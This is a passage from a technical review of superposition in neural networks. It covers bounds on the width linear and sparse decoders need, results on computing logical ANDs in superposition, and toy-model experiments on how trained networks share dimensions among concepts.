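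For the worked case, the lower bound is about 1,260 times a constant that Alon's theorem leaves unspecified. A cruder version of the argument gives an explicit number. Each row of M can have at most 19 positive and 19 negative entries of size 0.025 or more outside the diagonal, because 20 of the same sign would break the guarantee. Divide each row by its diagonal entry, which is above 0.5, and then square every entry of the matrix. In each row, the squares of the new entries add up to less than 9.25, with 1 from the diagonal, less than 2 from the large entries and less than 6.25 from the million small ones. The eigenvalue argument behind the Welch bound then shows that the new matrix has rank at least m/9.25, or about 108,000. Squaring the entries of a matrix of rank d gives a matrix of rank at most d(d + 1)/2, so d must be at least 465.

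A linear map that works on every input therefore needs at least 465 dimensions in this case, and 88,000 are enough. The lower bound is only about twice the 216 given by the formula for sparse optimization. The quadratic barrier is proven as a statement about growth, but the proofs don't establish how many extra dimensions it requires at k = 20.

### Adding a bias and an activation function

Neurons also add a constant, or bias, to their weighted sum and apply an activation function such as ReLU. Garg and colleagues proved that the required width still grows as (k²/log k) log(m/k). They considered on-off concepts and required only that neuron i be positive exactly when concept i is active. An increasing activation function preserves order, so if a neuron's output separates active from inactive cases, some threshold on its weighted sum does too. Their lower bound also applies to these thresholds.

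This doesn't contradict the earlier example of two concepts in one dimension, where ReLU raised R² from 0.5 to about 0.99, because that R² was an average over inputs. The ReLU decoder still failed whenever both concepts were active. ReLU can make typical readings much more accurate without extending the guarantee to every input. The theorem also covers only one step of weighted sums, so it doesn't limit a decoder that uses its first estimates to correct later ones.

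### Writing directions and reading directions

The lower bound had to allow reading directions that differ from the directions aᵢ that write concepts into h. Garg and colleagues show how different they can be. Start with nearly perpendicular directions cᵢ and two further directions a* and b*, nearly perpendicular to them and to each other. Then set

aᵢ = cᵢ + 3a* and bᵢ = cᵢ + 3b*

The products bᵢ·aᵢ are close to 1 and the products bᵢ·aⱼ, for j ≠ i, are close to 0, so the concepts can be read back. Yet any two writing directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, because they share the large component a*. A concept's own writing and reading directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

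High overlap between writing directions therefore doesn't prove that concepts interfere. However, by the paper's bound, the example may need 256 times the usual width, and it relies on vectors about 3.2 times as long as usual. If no vector is longer than 1, the similarity between a concept's writing and reading directions must be at least 1 − ε, so the two must nearly align for readings to be accurate.

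In a sparse autoencoder, a latent's encoder weights can therefore differ from its dictionary entry without either being wrong, because the encoder weights correspond to reading a concept and the dictionary entry to writing it.

Separate reading directions can't remove interference altogether. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) extends the eigenvalue argument to this case. If each reading direction returns its own concept at full strength, the squared interference between two concepts averages at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), the same floor as for a single set of directions. For large m, this floor corresponds to a typical overlap of 1/√d.

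### Most inputs instead of every input

The worst-case proof assumes that all the interference has the same sign. For a typical input, positive and negative contributions largely cancel. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) calculates how much this cancellation helps.

Fix a set of k active concepts and then draw all the directions at random, independently of their values. The interference in a reading is a sum of up to k overlaps with random signs, each about 1/√d in size. Its typical size is √(k/d), whereas k overlaps of the same sign would add up to k/√d. Large values are very unlikely:

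P(|error in one reading| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/(2k))

Adding this probability over all m concepts gives at most δ when

d ≥ 2k ln(2m/δ)/ε²

For the worked case, the proven figure is about 3,060 dimensions. A normal approximation, which Vompa also derives, gives about 2,630, so the proven figure isn't much higher than necessary. Vompa compared the approximation with simulations of up to 4,096 concepts in up to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials per setting. The approximation closely matched the observed failure rate where failures were rare.

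Interference is much larger for the worst inputs than for typical ones. At 3,060 dimensions, 20 randomly chosen concepts produce interference of about 0.08 in the reading of another concept. The 20 concepts whose random directions overlap most with that reading produce about 1.6 in total, enough to make an absent concept look more than fully present. Nearly every concept has such a set of 20, but a random input almost never contains it.

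Vompa's inequality also explains the second factor of k. Covering every input with on-off concepts requires summing the failure probability over all possible sets of 20 concepts as well. The logarithm of the number of sets is about k ln(m/k), so the required width grows by a factor of roughly k. In the worked case this gives about 40,000 dimensions, less than half the 88,000 from the overlap argument, so 88,000 is sufficient but not necessary.

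The probability in Vompa's guarantee is taken over random directions as well as inputs, but a trained network has one fixed set of directions. If the inputs are drawn independently of the directions, a smaller δ solves this problem. At δ = 0.0001, at least 99 percent of random sets of directions fail on at most 1 percent of inputs. The required width rises only to about 3,800, because δ appears inside a logarithm.

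Linear readings are far better suited to detecting concepts than to measuring their values. Reducing the error from 0.5 to 0.05 multiplies the width they need by 100, to about 306,000, whereas sparse optimization recovers the values exactly at a width of 458.

For detection alone, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, found the exact threshold for random directions. Their theorem covers logical functions of several concepts, but for reading single on-off concepts it reduces to

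d = k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))²

As k and m/k grow, all readings are almost certainly right if d is a little above this value, and at least one is almost certainly wrong if d is a little below it. The formula gives about 1,190 dimensions in the worked case, although k = 20 is small for a result that holds in the limit. The formula assumes the best common threshold, which is 0.68 here. This threshold is above the midpoint because the inactive concepts vastly outnumber the active ones and so have more chances to cause an error. With a threshold of 0.5, the formula would give about 2,210 dimensions.

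For random directions and most inputs, a width of order k log m is necessary and sufficient for a linear decoder. Sparse optimization has a much smaller advantage in this case. When log k is small compared with log m, Li and colleagues' formula approaches 2k ln m, close to the 2k ln(m/k) of sparse optimization. The gap between the two decoders is large only if they must succeed on every input or return accurate values.

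### Guarantees for a given set of directions

Ivanitskiy and colleagues start from a fixed set of directions and make only the inputs random, which is closer to the situation of a trained network. Each concept is on with probability p, independently of the rest. The decoder computes ReLU(Aᵀh + b), with a bias b that puts each threshold halfway between the average readings for an active and an inactive concept. Suppose the directions form a tight frame, meaning that their total squared overlap is as small as possible. Then the decoder finds exactly the active concepts with probability at least 1 − δ when

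k ≤ d(1/(8 ln(2m/δ)) − μ/6)

where k = pm is the average number active and μ is the coherence. If μ is much smaller than 1/log m, up to about d/log m concepts can be active. Compressed-sensing researchers had studied this kind of decoder before. *Why Gabor Frames?* (2010) gives efficiently checkable conditions under which it recovers a randomly chosen set of k active concepts.

With μ = 0 the formula gives 3,060 dimensions, the same as in Vompa's calculation. But the right-hand side is positive only if μ is below 0.039, and a million random directions reach such a low coherence only at about 36,000 dimensions. Meeting the full condition with random directions takes more than 40,000. The theorem has the advantage of applying to one particular set of directions, but it is weak for random ones at this size because it depends on the single worst pair.

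For the worst case, Ivanitskiy and colleagues found an exact test. The threshold for a concept must lie above the highest reading it can have when inactive and below the lowest it can have when active. This is possible for every input with at most k active concepts exactly when, for each concept,

(sum of its k largest positive overlaps) + (sum of its k − 1 largest negative overlaps, in size) < 1

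Anyone who knows the directions can check this condition by sorting their inner products. In an equiangular tight frame with m much larger than d, every overlap is about 1/√d in size, so the test allows about √d/2 active concepts, or 32 at a width of 4,096 if such a frame exists. For random directions, the guaranteed number is on the order of √(d/log m). With a million concepts at this width, the theorem guarantees two and rules out more than 215, both with a probability of at least 90 percent.

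### An encoder that corrects its readings

Vompa tried replacing the single-step encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder with a multi-step one, called IHT-SAE after iterative hard thresholding, a compressed-sensing method. It starts with ordinary latents u and then repeats three operations. First, it computes r = h − Du, the part of h not reconstructed from the current latents. It then adds ηDᵀr to the latents, where η is a learned step size. The third operation keeps only the k largest latents and sets any negative ones to zero.

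With the earlier directions a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (0.6, 0.8) and true values of 1 and 0.5, h = (1.3, 0.4). Projecting h onto the two directions gives 1.3 and 1.1, because each reading includes part of the other concept's value. One correction with η = 0.5 changes the estimates to 0.97 and 0.71. Further corrections bring the pair closer to (1, 0.5).

Vompa tested the encoder on activations from the image model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B, using 32 active latents. For CLIP, sixteen corrections raised the share of variance explained from 0.70 to 0.76. For Qwen, that share was already 0.999, so a more informative measure was the increase in the model's next-token loss when the reconstruction replaced the activations. The loss rose by 0.100 without corrections, 0.098 with four and 0.132 with sixteen. It rose by only 0.041 with another encoder, which subtracts each latent's contribution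 before choosing the next. Vompa attributes this to a few very large latents in language models, which are best removed first. The tests measured reconstruction, so they don't show that either encoder found the models' own concepts.

A network could also reduce interference when it writes concepts. If interference from the other active concepts would make a concept with value 1 read as 0, writing it with value 2 corrects the reading, although this also changes the other readings. Vompa used an optimizer to choose all the written values together, and this worked better than writing the true values. Whether language models do anything similar is unknown.

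### Precision and noise

The number of dimensions alone doesn't limit how much a layer can store. Suppose d = 1 and concept i has the "direction" 2⁻ⁱ. Then the i-th binary digit of h after the point is 1 exactly when concept i is active, so a single number can store a million on-off concepts. But h must be precise to a million binary digits, and even a tiny error destroys most of them.

Identifying which 20 of a million concepts are active means distinguishing about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ possible sets, which takes about 338 bits. Shi and colleagues give a limit of (1 + 2R/s)ᵈ distinguishable activation vectors for a layer with d dimensions, where each coordinate lies between −R and R and its distinguishable values are at least s apart. With 16 bits per coordinate, the layer needs at least 22 dimensions to represent every set. If noise leaves only four distinguishable levels per coordinate, or 2 bits,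 it needs at least 169.

These minimums apply to every decoder and every way of storing the concepts, but they are necessary, not sufficient. No one has shown that a practical decoder could work with 22 dimensions. The number of possible sets also explains why k log(m/k) appears in compressed sensing. Its natural logarithm is 234, close to the 216 from that formula. If each dimension carries a fixed amount of usable information, the width must grow roughly in proportion to k log(m/k).

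Linear readings can tolerate noise about as large as the signal in each coordinate. Vompa divides the permitted error between interference and noise. Giving half to each quadruples the width in the worked case, to about 12,200 dimensions. Each coordinate can then have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of about 0.04, which adds a failure probability of 0.01. The signal from 20 concepts spread over 12,200 coordinates also has a typical size of about 0.04 in each. The reading still works because it combines thousands of coordinates, so the noise largely cancels while the signal adds up.

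### Which guarantee fits a trained network

For a trained network, a guarantee for every input is stricter than necessary, because it covers combinations of concepts that no text will ever contain. A guarantee for one given input is too weak, because the network processes a huge number of inputs.

Vompa's inequality also covers cases between a single input and every possible input. For a list of N inputs fixed before the directions are drawn, m becomes mN inside the logarithm. With ten trillion inputs, about 7,850 dimensions are enough to give a 99 percent probability that readout succeeds on all of them. A layer of width 4,096 could handle 10 active concepts on such a list, compared with 26 for a single input and 4 for the every-input construction. If directions were random, this would probably be the most realistic of the estimates.

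The estimate can be too optimistic when concepts are correlated, because concepts that occur together are often related, and a network may give related concepts similar directions. In 4,096 dimensions, 20 active concepts with random directions cause interference of about 0.07. If each concept instead overlaps the reading direction by 0.03 with the same sign, the interference adds up to 0.6 and the reading fails, even though 0.03 is only about twice the typical random overlap.

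Correlation can also help, because a probe trained on real data can learn to avoid frequent sources of interference. If 200 concepts often accompany the one we want to read, a reading direction in 4,096 dimensions can be made perpendicular to all 200. If the concept directions are random, the reading direction keeps about 95 percent of its squared length after this adjustment. But such a probe could fail on unusual combinations, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas in July", where the concepts that normally accompany Christmas are missing.

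Some evidence suggests that learned directions differ from random ones. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 published matrices, 24 of them sparse autoencoder dictionaries and 16 from the layers of a language model. For each, they found the smallest number of active concepts at which some concept can't be read by any linear decoder with a threshold. This number was 4 to 40 lower for the learned matrices than for random matrices of the same shape. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of one model had nearly the same average interference as random directions, which suggests that the difference comes from what the model learned, not from how the autoencoders were trained. But the result concerns the worst concept on the worst input, and the columns of a dictionary may not be the model's concept directions. The result is a reason to distrust formulas for random directions, but it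 can't be used to work out how much width a real model needs.

The every-input guarantee matters most when someone is looking for inputs that make a probe fail. At 3,060 dimensions, a random input almost never causes an error. But nearly every concept has a set of 20 others that would make it look present, and someone who can choose the input might find such a set.

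## Theory: how many concepts a layer can compute with

A network also has to turn the concepts it stores into new ones. From "is in French" and "mentions a dog", a layer might compute "is a French text about a dog", which is the logical AND of the two. Reading such ANDs from a stored vector takes little extra width. Li and colleagues found the threshold at which a decoder with random directions gets every pairwise AND right on most inputs:

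d = k(3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))²

For a million concepts with 20 active, the formula gives about 3,200 dimensions for reading pairs of concepts, compared with 1,190 for reading the concepts themselves. But it assumes a separate readout unit for each of about 500 billion pairs, far more than a layer with a few thousand neurons can hold. The layer has to write its new concepts into a few thousand dimensions using only the weights it has, and any errors pass to the next layer.

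### Counting the weights

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proved the first limits on this kind of computation. In its main family of tasks, the network receives m on-off concepts and must output the AND of each pair in an ordered list of m′ pairs. Each list defines a different task. In a second family, the network must reorder its inputs. A single architecture must handle every task in a family, with only its weights changing between tasks.

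Suppose the weights take B bits in total. There are 2ᴮ ways to set them, and each setting computes one function, so 2ᴮ must be at least the number of tasks. Reordering a single list of m′ pairs gives m′! tasks, so B must be at least log₂(m′!), or roughly m′ log₂ m′. A layer with d inputs and d outputs has d² weights. If the number of layers and the bits per weight are fixed, B is proportional to d², and m′ can grow no faster than d²/log d.

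Allowing mistakes barely changes this. If the network may be wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, with ε below 1/2, no single setting of the weights can stay within that error on two tasks whose answers differ on more than 2ε of the inputs. Adler and Shavit found a collection of tasks, any two of which differ by this much, that is still large enough to require on the order of m′ log m′ bits. Shi and colleagues point out that the test inputs must be the pairs on the list, because a network that always answered "no" could be right on almost all possible pairs.

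The argument holds for any activation function, because it only counts settings. But the limit applies to a whole family of tasks, so a network for one particular task may need far fewer weights. The logarithm also depends on the order of the outputs. If only the set of pairs matters and mistakes are allowed, the proven minimum falls to the order of m′ bits, which still limits m′ to the order of d².

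### A construction close to the limit

Adler and Shavit also designed a network that nearly reaches this limit. Each concept gets a random set of coordinates, on the order of log m of them, and adds 1 to each when it is active. Averaging a concept's coordinates gives 1 if it is active and a small number if it is not, so a threshold of 1/2 separates the two cases.

Applying that threshold to every concept separately would take m neurons, but the layer has only d. The network therefore combines reading and rewriting in a single d × d matrix, which writes back every concept's reading, including its errors, before any threshold can remove them. In the reordering task, ignoring constants, each coordinate belongs to m(log m)/d concepts, and each inactive concept has a false reading of about (log m)/d. These errors are all positive, so they add up to about m(log m)²/d² at each coordinate. The total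 must stay below 1/4 for the neurons to round each coordinate correctly, which requires a width on the order of √m log m.

To compute an AND, the network writes both inputs onto the same new set of coordinates, which Adler and Shavit call an output channel. With a bias of −1, these coordinates carry 1 if both inputs are active, 0 if one is, and −1 if neither is. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so a signal remains only when both inputs are active. A second round of reading and rewriting reduces the noise and prepares the result for the next layer.

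Output channels work well when each concept appears in few pairs. The full construction handles concepts that appear in more than m′^(1/4) pairs separately, because their signals would spread into too many channels. It needs a width on the order of √m′ log m′ and a fixed number of layers. Its outputs are exact, so any number of these blocks can run in sequence.

The main restriction is that at most two input concepts may be active. Allowing k active concepts multiplies the width by a factor on the order of k2ᵏ log m. For k = 20, k2ᵏ alone is about 21 million.

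### All pairs at once

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) starts with a different task, computing the ANDs of all m(m − 1)/2 pairs of concepts. One neuron per pair would be enough, since ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1) is 1 when both concepts are active and 0 otherwise. The paper's layer instead shares neurons between pairs. Each neuron takes a random subset of the concepts with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it responds whenever at least two concepts in its subset are active.

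To read "French and dog", one averages the neurons whose subsets contain both concepts. If both are active, all these neurons respond. If only "French" is active, one of these neurons responds only if its subset contains another active concept, which is rare when k is small. For a fixed k, the required width grows only as a power of log m, divided by the square of the permitted error. But the power in the proof is eight, and Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ m)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million concepts. Using one neuron per pair would take 500 billion neurons, so the proven saving is modest at this size.

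If the inputs are in superposition, the width grows roughly as √m, so a layer of width d could compute on the order of d⁴ ANDs. This doesn't break Adler and Shavit's limit, because computing all pairs is one fixed task and the weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute. The pairs are instead chosen in the readout, which has its own weight vector for each AND and doesn't count towards the width.

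Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights lets a linear probe read the AND of every pair of concepts. So a probe that detects "French text about a dog" may have found a by-product that training did not create and later layers do not use. The researchers suggest that their result could explain why probes on language models can detect arbitrary logical combinations of concepts.

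### Errors from layer to layer

In a deep network, the outputs of one AND layer become the inputs of the next. Each layer's readings are slightly wrong, and the errors can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues therefore follow each AND layer with an error-correction layer, which reduces the interference by rounding the readings towards 0 or 1. With these layers, a network of width d can imitate a logical circuit with about d^1.5 gates in each layer, ignoring logarithmic factors, on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. The network has twice as many layers as the circuit, and the number of concepts active at each stage must stay small. Shi and colleagues caution that Hänni and colleagues support this result with a proof sketch and draft supporting material.

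Borobia and colleagues traced the exponent 1.5 to a mismatch between the two kinds of layer. For a fixed k, again ignoring logarithms, an AND layer leaves an error of about 1/√d, and the correction layer works only if the incoming error is below d^(1/4)/√m. At a width of 4,096, the error is about 1/64 and the limit is 8/√m, so they are equal when m is 262,144, or d^1.5. With more concepts, the proof no longer guarantees that the correction works. A better linear readout wouldn't help much, because interference of about 1/√d is unavoidable when m is much larger than d. Adler and Shavit's network restores exact zeros and ones after every stage, so it passes on no error, and it can compute on the order of d²/(log d)² outputs.

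This account explains where the proof of Hänni and colleagues stops, but it doesn't show that every network with approximate readings has the same limit, since a different correction layer might tolerate larger errors. Shi and colleagues argue that exactness alone can't explain the differences between published widths, because a threshold makes any on-off reading with an error below 1/2 exact. The results also cover different tasks and inputs. The width in the circuit result grows as k², while the width in the near-quadratic construction grows as k2ᵏ, so the near-quadratic construction has the advantage only when very few concepts are active.

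### Storage and computation at one width

The table compares the results at a width of 4,096, with every unknown constant set to 1, logarithms in base 2, and k treated as a small fixed number.

| Result | Formula | Number of concepts at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | m = 2ᵈ | 10¹²³³ |
| Computation, upper limit of Adler and Shavit | m′ log₂ m′ = d² | 850,000 |
| Computation, construction of Adler and Shavit | √m′ log₂ m′ = d | 65,536 |
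| Computation, circuits of Hänni and colleagues | m = d^1.5 | 262,144 |

These figures illustrate rates of growth and don't predict a real layer's capacity. The upper limit assumes one bit per weight, and 16 bits would raise it to about 11 million. The storage figure is even less realistic because it ignores the tolerance for overlap. The explicit polynomial construction stores 4.4 trillion directions at this width with overlaps of at most 0.094, which is still about five million times the 850,000 in the table. The circuits of Hänni and colleagues seem to outperform the near-quadratic construction only because the formula for their circuits omits logarithmic factors.

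The constructions look much weaker with 20 active concepts. Including the factor k² in the circuit formula reduces 262,144 gates to about 33, far fewer than the layer's 4,096 dimensions. Adler and Shavit's factor of 21 million rules out their construction at this width too. Neither result therefore shows that a layer of this width can compute in superposition with 20 concepts active.

### Whether training finds such solutions

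Researchers designed these networks by hand, and training may not find anything similar. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output ReLU(zᵢ) for each of 100 sparse inputs. A network without superposition could compute 50 of these outputs perfectly and ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower error, which they took as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

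Bhagat and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found another explanation. The network had a connection that carried the inputs past the neurons to the output, through random directions that overlapped slightly. This was equivalent to training a plain network to produce ReLU(z) + Mz, where the matrix M mixes the inputs. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage disappeared, even in a network that had first trained with the mixing. Their evidence came from single training runs, and they didn't fully explain how the network exploited M.

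Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the extra connection and changed the loss. The network still learned only half of the 100 functions when trained on the squared error, but it computed all of them about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. The fourth power penalises large errors much more heavily. One error of 1 adds about as much as ten errors of 0.3 to the squared loss, but twelve times as much to the fourth-power loss. Every exponent they tried between 2.5 and 8 gave a similar solution.

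In this solution, each input activates a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of ten to twelve inputs. To test whether the sets identify the inputs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activation values produced by one input onto the neurons of another. The largest output then belonged to the second input in every case. They also built a network from randomly generated sets with little overlap, using three adjustable numbers for all its weights. Its loss was 1.12 times the trained network's, compared with 26 times for the best alternative without superposition.

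This is good evidence that the small network computes in superposition. Its sets resemble the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues, but it has one layer, no error correction and outputs that are systematically too small. Borobia and colleagues trained similar networks with up to 400 neurons and twice as many inputs, and again calculated how many concepts can be active before linear decoders with a threshold fail in the worst case. With the fourth-power loss, the limit rose from 4 at a width of 50 to 10 at a width of 400. At the same widths, the limit was 3 and 8 with untrained random weights, so training added only one or two concepts. With the squared loss, the limit was at most 1.

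Networks trained on other tasks have learned other solutions. Shi and colleagues report that Adler, Alistarh and Shavit found output channels in small networks trained on selected ANDs. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in networks trained on all pairwise ANDs, unlike the sparse circuits in the theoretical constructions. Language models aren't usually trained on squared or fourth-power error, so these experiments don't establish which solution a language model would learn.

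There is some indirect evidence that language models correct errors. Heimersheim and Mendel made small changes to the activations of GPT-2 small and found regions in which the output hardly changed. A layer that rounds away interference would produce such plateaus, but Hänni and colleagues consider this only weak evidence for their mechanism.

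## Controlled experiments: small networks trained on known concepts

The theory describes which sets of directions can exist and how well a decoder could read them. To find out which directions training produces, researchers build small networks whose inputs are the concept values themselves. They can then check every direction and every reading against the right answer, which nobody can do with a language model. However, the experimenter decides how many concepts there are, how often each is active, how they are correlated and what the network has to do with them, and the results depend on all of these choices.

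### The 2022 toy model

Elhage and colleagues generated inputs directly in concept space. Each of the m entries of z is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the other entries. The network compresses z to d numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wz

ẑ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W plays the part of the matrix A in the standard model, except that training sets the length of each column wᵢ as well as its direction. A length near 1 means that the network represents the concept, and a length near 0 means that it doesn't. The same matrix writes and reads, so each concept's reading direction is also its writing direction. Training minimises the average over inputs of

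I₁(z₁ − ẑ₁)² + I₂(z₂ − ẑ₂)² + … + Iₘ(zₘ − ẑₘ)²

The weight Iᵢ represents the importance of concept i, since some properties of an input matter more to a network's task than others.

If we remove the ReLU, superposition disappears. The loss of the linear network then behaves like

sum of Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² over all i + sum of Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)² over all i ≠ j

The first sum penalises leaving concepts out, and the second penalises overlap. The best solution stores the d most important concepts in perpendicular directions and ignores the rest, no matter how rare the concepts are.

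The ReLU removes some of the interference caused by overlap. Suppose only concept j is active, with value 1. The reading of another concept i is ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bᵢ), which is zero if the overlap is negative. A negative bias also removes the effect of small positive overlaps, but it lowers the reading of concept i when that concept is active. Serious interference then occurs only when two or more concepts are active at once. As in the earlier one-dimensional example, the benefit of sharing dimensions therefore outweighs the interference once the concepts are rare enough.

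### A dimension of its own, a shared one, or none

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained the network on five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all five were always active, the network gave the two most important concepts perpendicular directions and did not represent the others. When each concept was absent from 80 percent of inputs, the network represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions and left out the least important. At 90 percent, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. With 20 concepts in five dimensions, the less important concepts began sharing dimensions first, and the most important did so only when concepts were active even more rarely.

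The boundaries between these outcomes can be worked out for two concepts in one dimension. Let the first have importance 1 and the second importance I. The network can represent only the first, only the second, or both in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). If the shared arrangement has no bias, the losses are:

| Arrangement | Loss |
|---|---|
| First concept only | I(p/3 − p²/4) |
| Second concept only | p/3 − p²/4 |
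| Both, in opposite directions | (1 + I)p²/6 |

The first two losses are the variance of the missing concept times its importance, because the best reading of a missing concept is its average. The third loss, from sharing, comes only from inputs where both concepts are active, and each reading is then too low by the smaller of the two values. Sharing gives the lowest loss when p is below 4/7 if the concepts are equally important, or below 0.16 if one is ten times as important as the other.

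Elhage and colleagues compared such calculations with trained networks, using ten networks for each combination of importance and sparsity. Both the calculations and the networks showed abrupt changes from one arrangement to another. The best solution changes abruptly where the loss curves of two arrangements cross.

### Shapes and fractions of a dimension

With more concepts, the arrangements become more varied. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on 400 equally important concepts in 30 dimensions and measured what fraction of a dimension each concept received:

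Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / (sum of (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)² over all j, including i)

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A concept that overlaps with no other gets a fraction of 1. Each member of an opposite pair gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The measured fractions clustered at a few values, each belonging to a geometric shape:

| Shape | Concepts | Dimensions | Fraction per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
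| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how charges that repel each other settle on a sphere. The network divided its 30 dimensions into small perpendicular subspaces with one shape in each, so concepts in different subspaces didn't interfere. For example, five charges on an ordinary sphere form two pyramids joined at a triangular base, but the networks split this shape into a triangle and a pair of opposite points. The three concepts in the triangle got 2/3 of a dimension each and the two in the pair got 1/2 each, instead of all five getting 3/5 each.

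The dimension gap within a shape is the inverse of the fraction, so none of these shapes has a gap above 8/3. The researchers suspected that such regular shapes are partly specific to their model. The shapes also change when the concepts are unequal. In a pentagon of concepts that were each active 5 percent of the time, making one concept rarer let its neighbours move closer to it. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution switched to two opposite pairs and left it out. Training often got stuck in the worse arrangement, so the team trained each network several times and kept the best result.

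### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned the fraction of a dimension into a budget. They defined the capacity of concept i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / (sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)² over all j)

This is Dᵢ with its numerator and denominator multiplied by ‖wᵢ‖². If the concepts are uncorrelated and have equal variance, it also equals the squared correlation between a concept's value and its linear reading wᵢ·h.

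The capacities of all concepts add up to at most d. To see why, let gᵢ be the i-th column of WᵀW, and let eᵢ be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Then

Cᵢ = (eᵢ·gᵢ)² / ‖gᵢ‖²

which is the squared length of eᵢ after projection onto the line through gᵢ. All the columns gᵢ lie in one subspace with at most d dimensions, because WᵀW has rank at most d. Projecting eᵢ onto the whole subspace leaves at least as much length as projecting it onto one line inside it. The squared lengths of the projections of e₁, …, eₘ onto a subspace always add up to the subspace's dimension, so the capacities add up to no more than d.

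This limits the average capacity per concept, not the number of concepts. With a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the average capacity is at most about 0.004. A concept with low capacity can still be readable, since capacity describes a linear reading. In the earlier example of two on-off concepts in one dimension, each has a capacity of 1/2, yet the ReLU decoder reached an R² of about 0.99.

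If extra capacity always lowers the loss, the best network allocates all d units of capacity where they lower it most. Two concepts that each get a fraction of a dimension must then benefit equally from a little more capacity. This sharing is stable only if there are diminishing returns, meaning that each further increase in capacity helps a concept less than the one before. With increasing returns, the loss is lowest when some concepts get whole dimensions and the rest get none.

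To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues built a network they could solve exactly. Its inputs x₁, …, xₘ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and it has to compute the single number v₁x₁² + … + vₘxₘ², where vᵢ is the importance of concept i. It has only d neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the inputs. With the best bias, the average loss is

(κ − 1) × (sum of (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² over all i) + 2 × (sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)² over all i ≠ j)

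Here κ is the kurtosis, the average of xᵢ⁴. It is 3 for a normal distribution and larger for a quantity that is usually zero and occasionally large. The first sum is the error in the squares that the network should compute, and the second comes from unwanted products xᵢxⱼ. A large κ makes overlap cheap in comparison. Minimising the loss shows that concept i shares dimensions exactly when

2λ/(κ − 1) < vᵢ < λ

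where λ depends on how much capacity is available. More important concepts get a whole dimension, and less important ones get nothing. At κ = 3 the two limits meet, so sharing requires a kurtosis above 3. If a concept is active with probability p and its values are then spread evenly around zero, κ is 1.8/p, which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.05, κ is 36, and concepts whose importance differs by a factor of up to 17.5 can share.

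The threshold of 3 is specific to this quadratic network, but networks with other activation functions showed the same broad pattern of all-or-nothing allocation for dense inputs and sharing for sparse ones. The geometry differed from that of the 2022 model. In the quadratic network, capacities changed smoothly, and all the concepts that shared dimensions overlapped in one large group instead of forming small separate groups. This difference affects interpretation, because with small separate groups a suitable rotation leaves each neuron with only a few concepts, whereas in one large group every neuron mixes many.

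### From some concepts to all of them

These networks were small enough to draw. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the 2022 model with 10,000 equally important concepts, of which 50 were active on average. Active concepts had values between 0 and 2. To count the represented concepts, they used

r = (sum of ‖wᵢ‖²)² / (sum of ‖wᵢ‖⁴)

which equals the number of nonzero columns when those columns all have the same length.

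In narrow networks, the columns split into two groups, one with lengths around 1 and the other with lengths near 0. All 10,000 concepts had the same statistics, so which ones the network left out was random. The number of represented concepts, r, exceeded the number of dimensions, d, at every width, so even the narrow networks showed superposition. As the width grew, r rose continuously until it reached 10,000, and the two groups merged into one. The ratio r/d peaked around this transition. Networks with 350 or more dimensions represented every concept, and at 350 dimensions r/d was about 29.

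The transition comes from a trade-off between two sources of error. Leaving out a concept adds an error equal to its variance, about 4p/3 for these values, regardless of width. Representing it adds interference from the roughly 50 active concepts to its reading, with a variance of about 4k/(3d) at the typical squared overlap of 1/d.

A negative bias keeps the interference from producing false readings of the inactive concepts. Since they outnumber the active ones by about 200 to 1, the bias has to be large. For very sparse inputs, the best choice approaches √(2 ln(m/k)) standard deviations of the interference. This bias also lowers the readings of active concepts. Longer columns can correct the average reading but not every individual value, which leaves a loss per concept of about

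(2/3) × p × (k/d) × ln(m/k)

Adding a concept also increases the interference in all the other readings, which doubles its real cost. Setting the doubled cost equal to 4p/3 gives the critical width:

d* = k ln(m/k)

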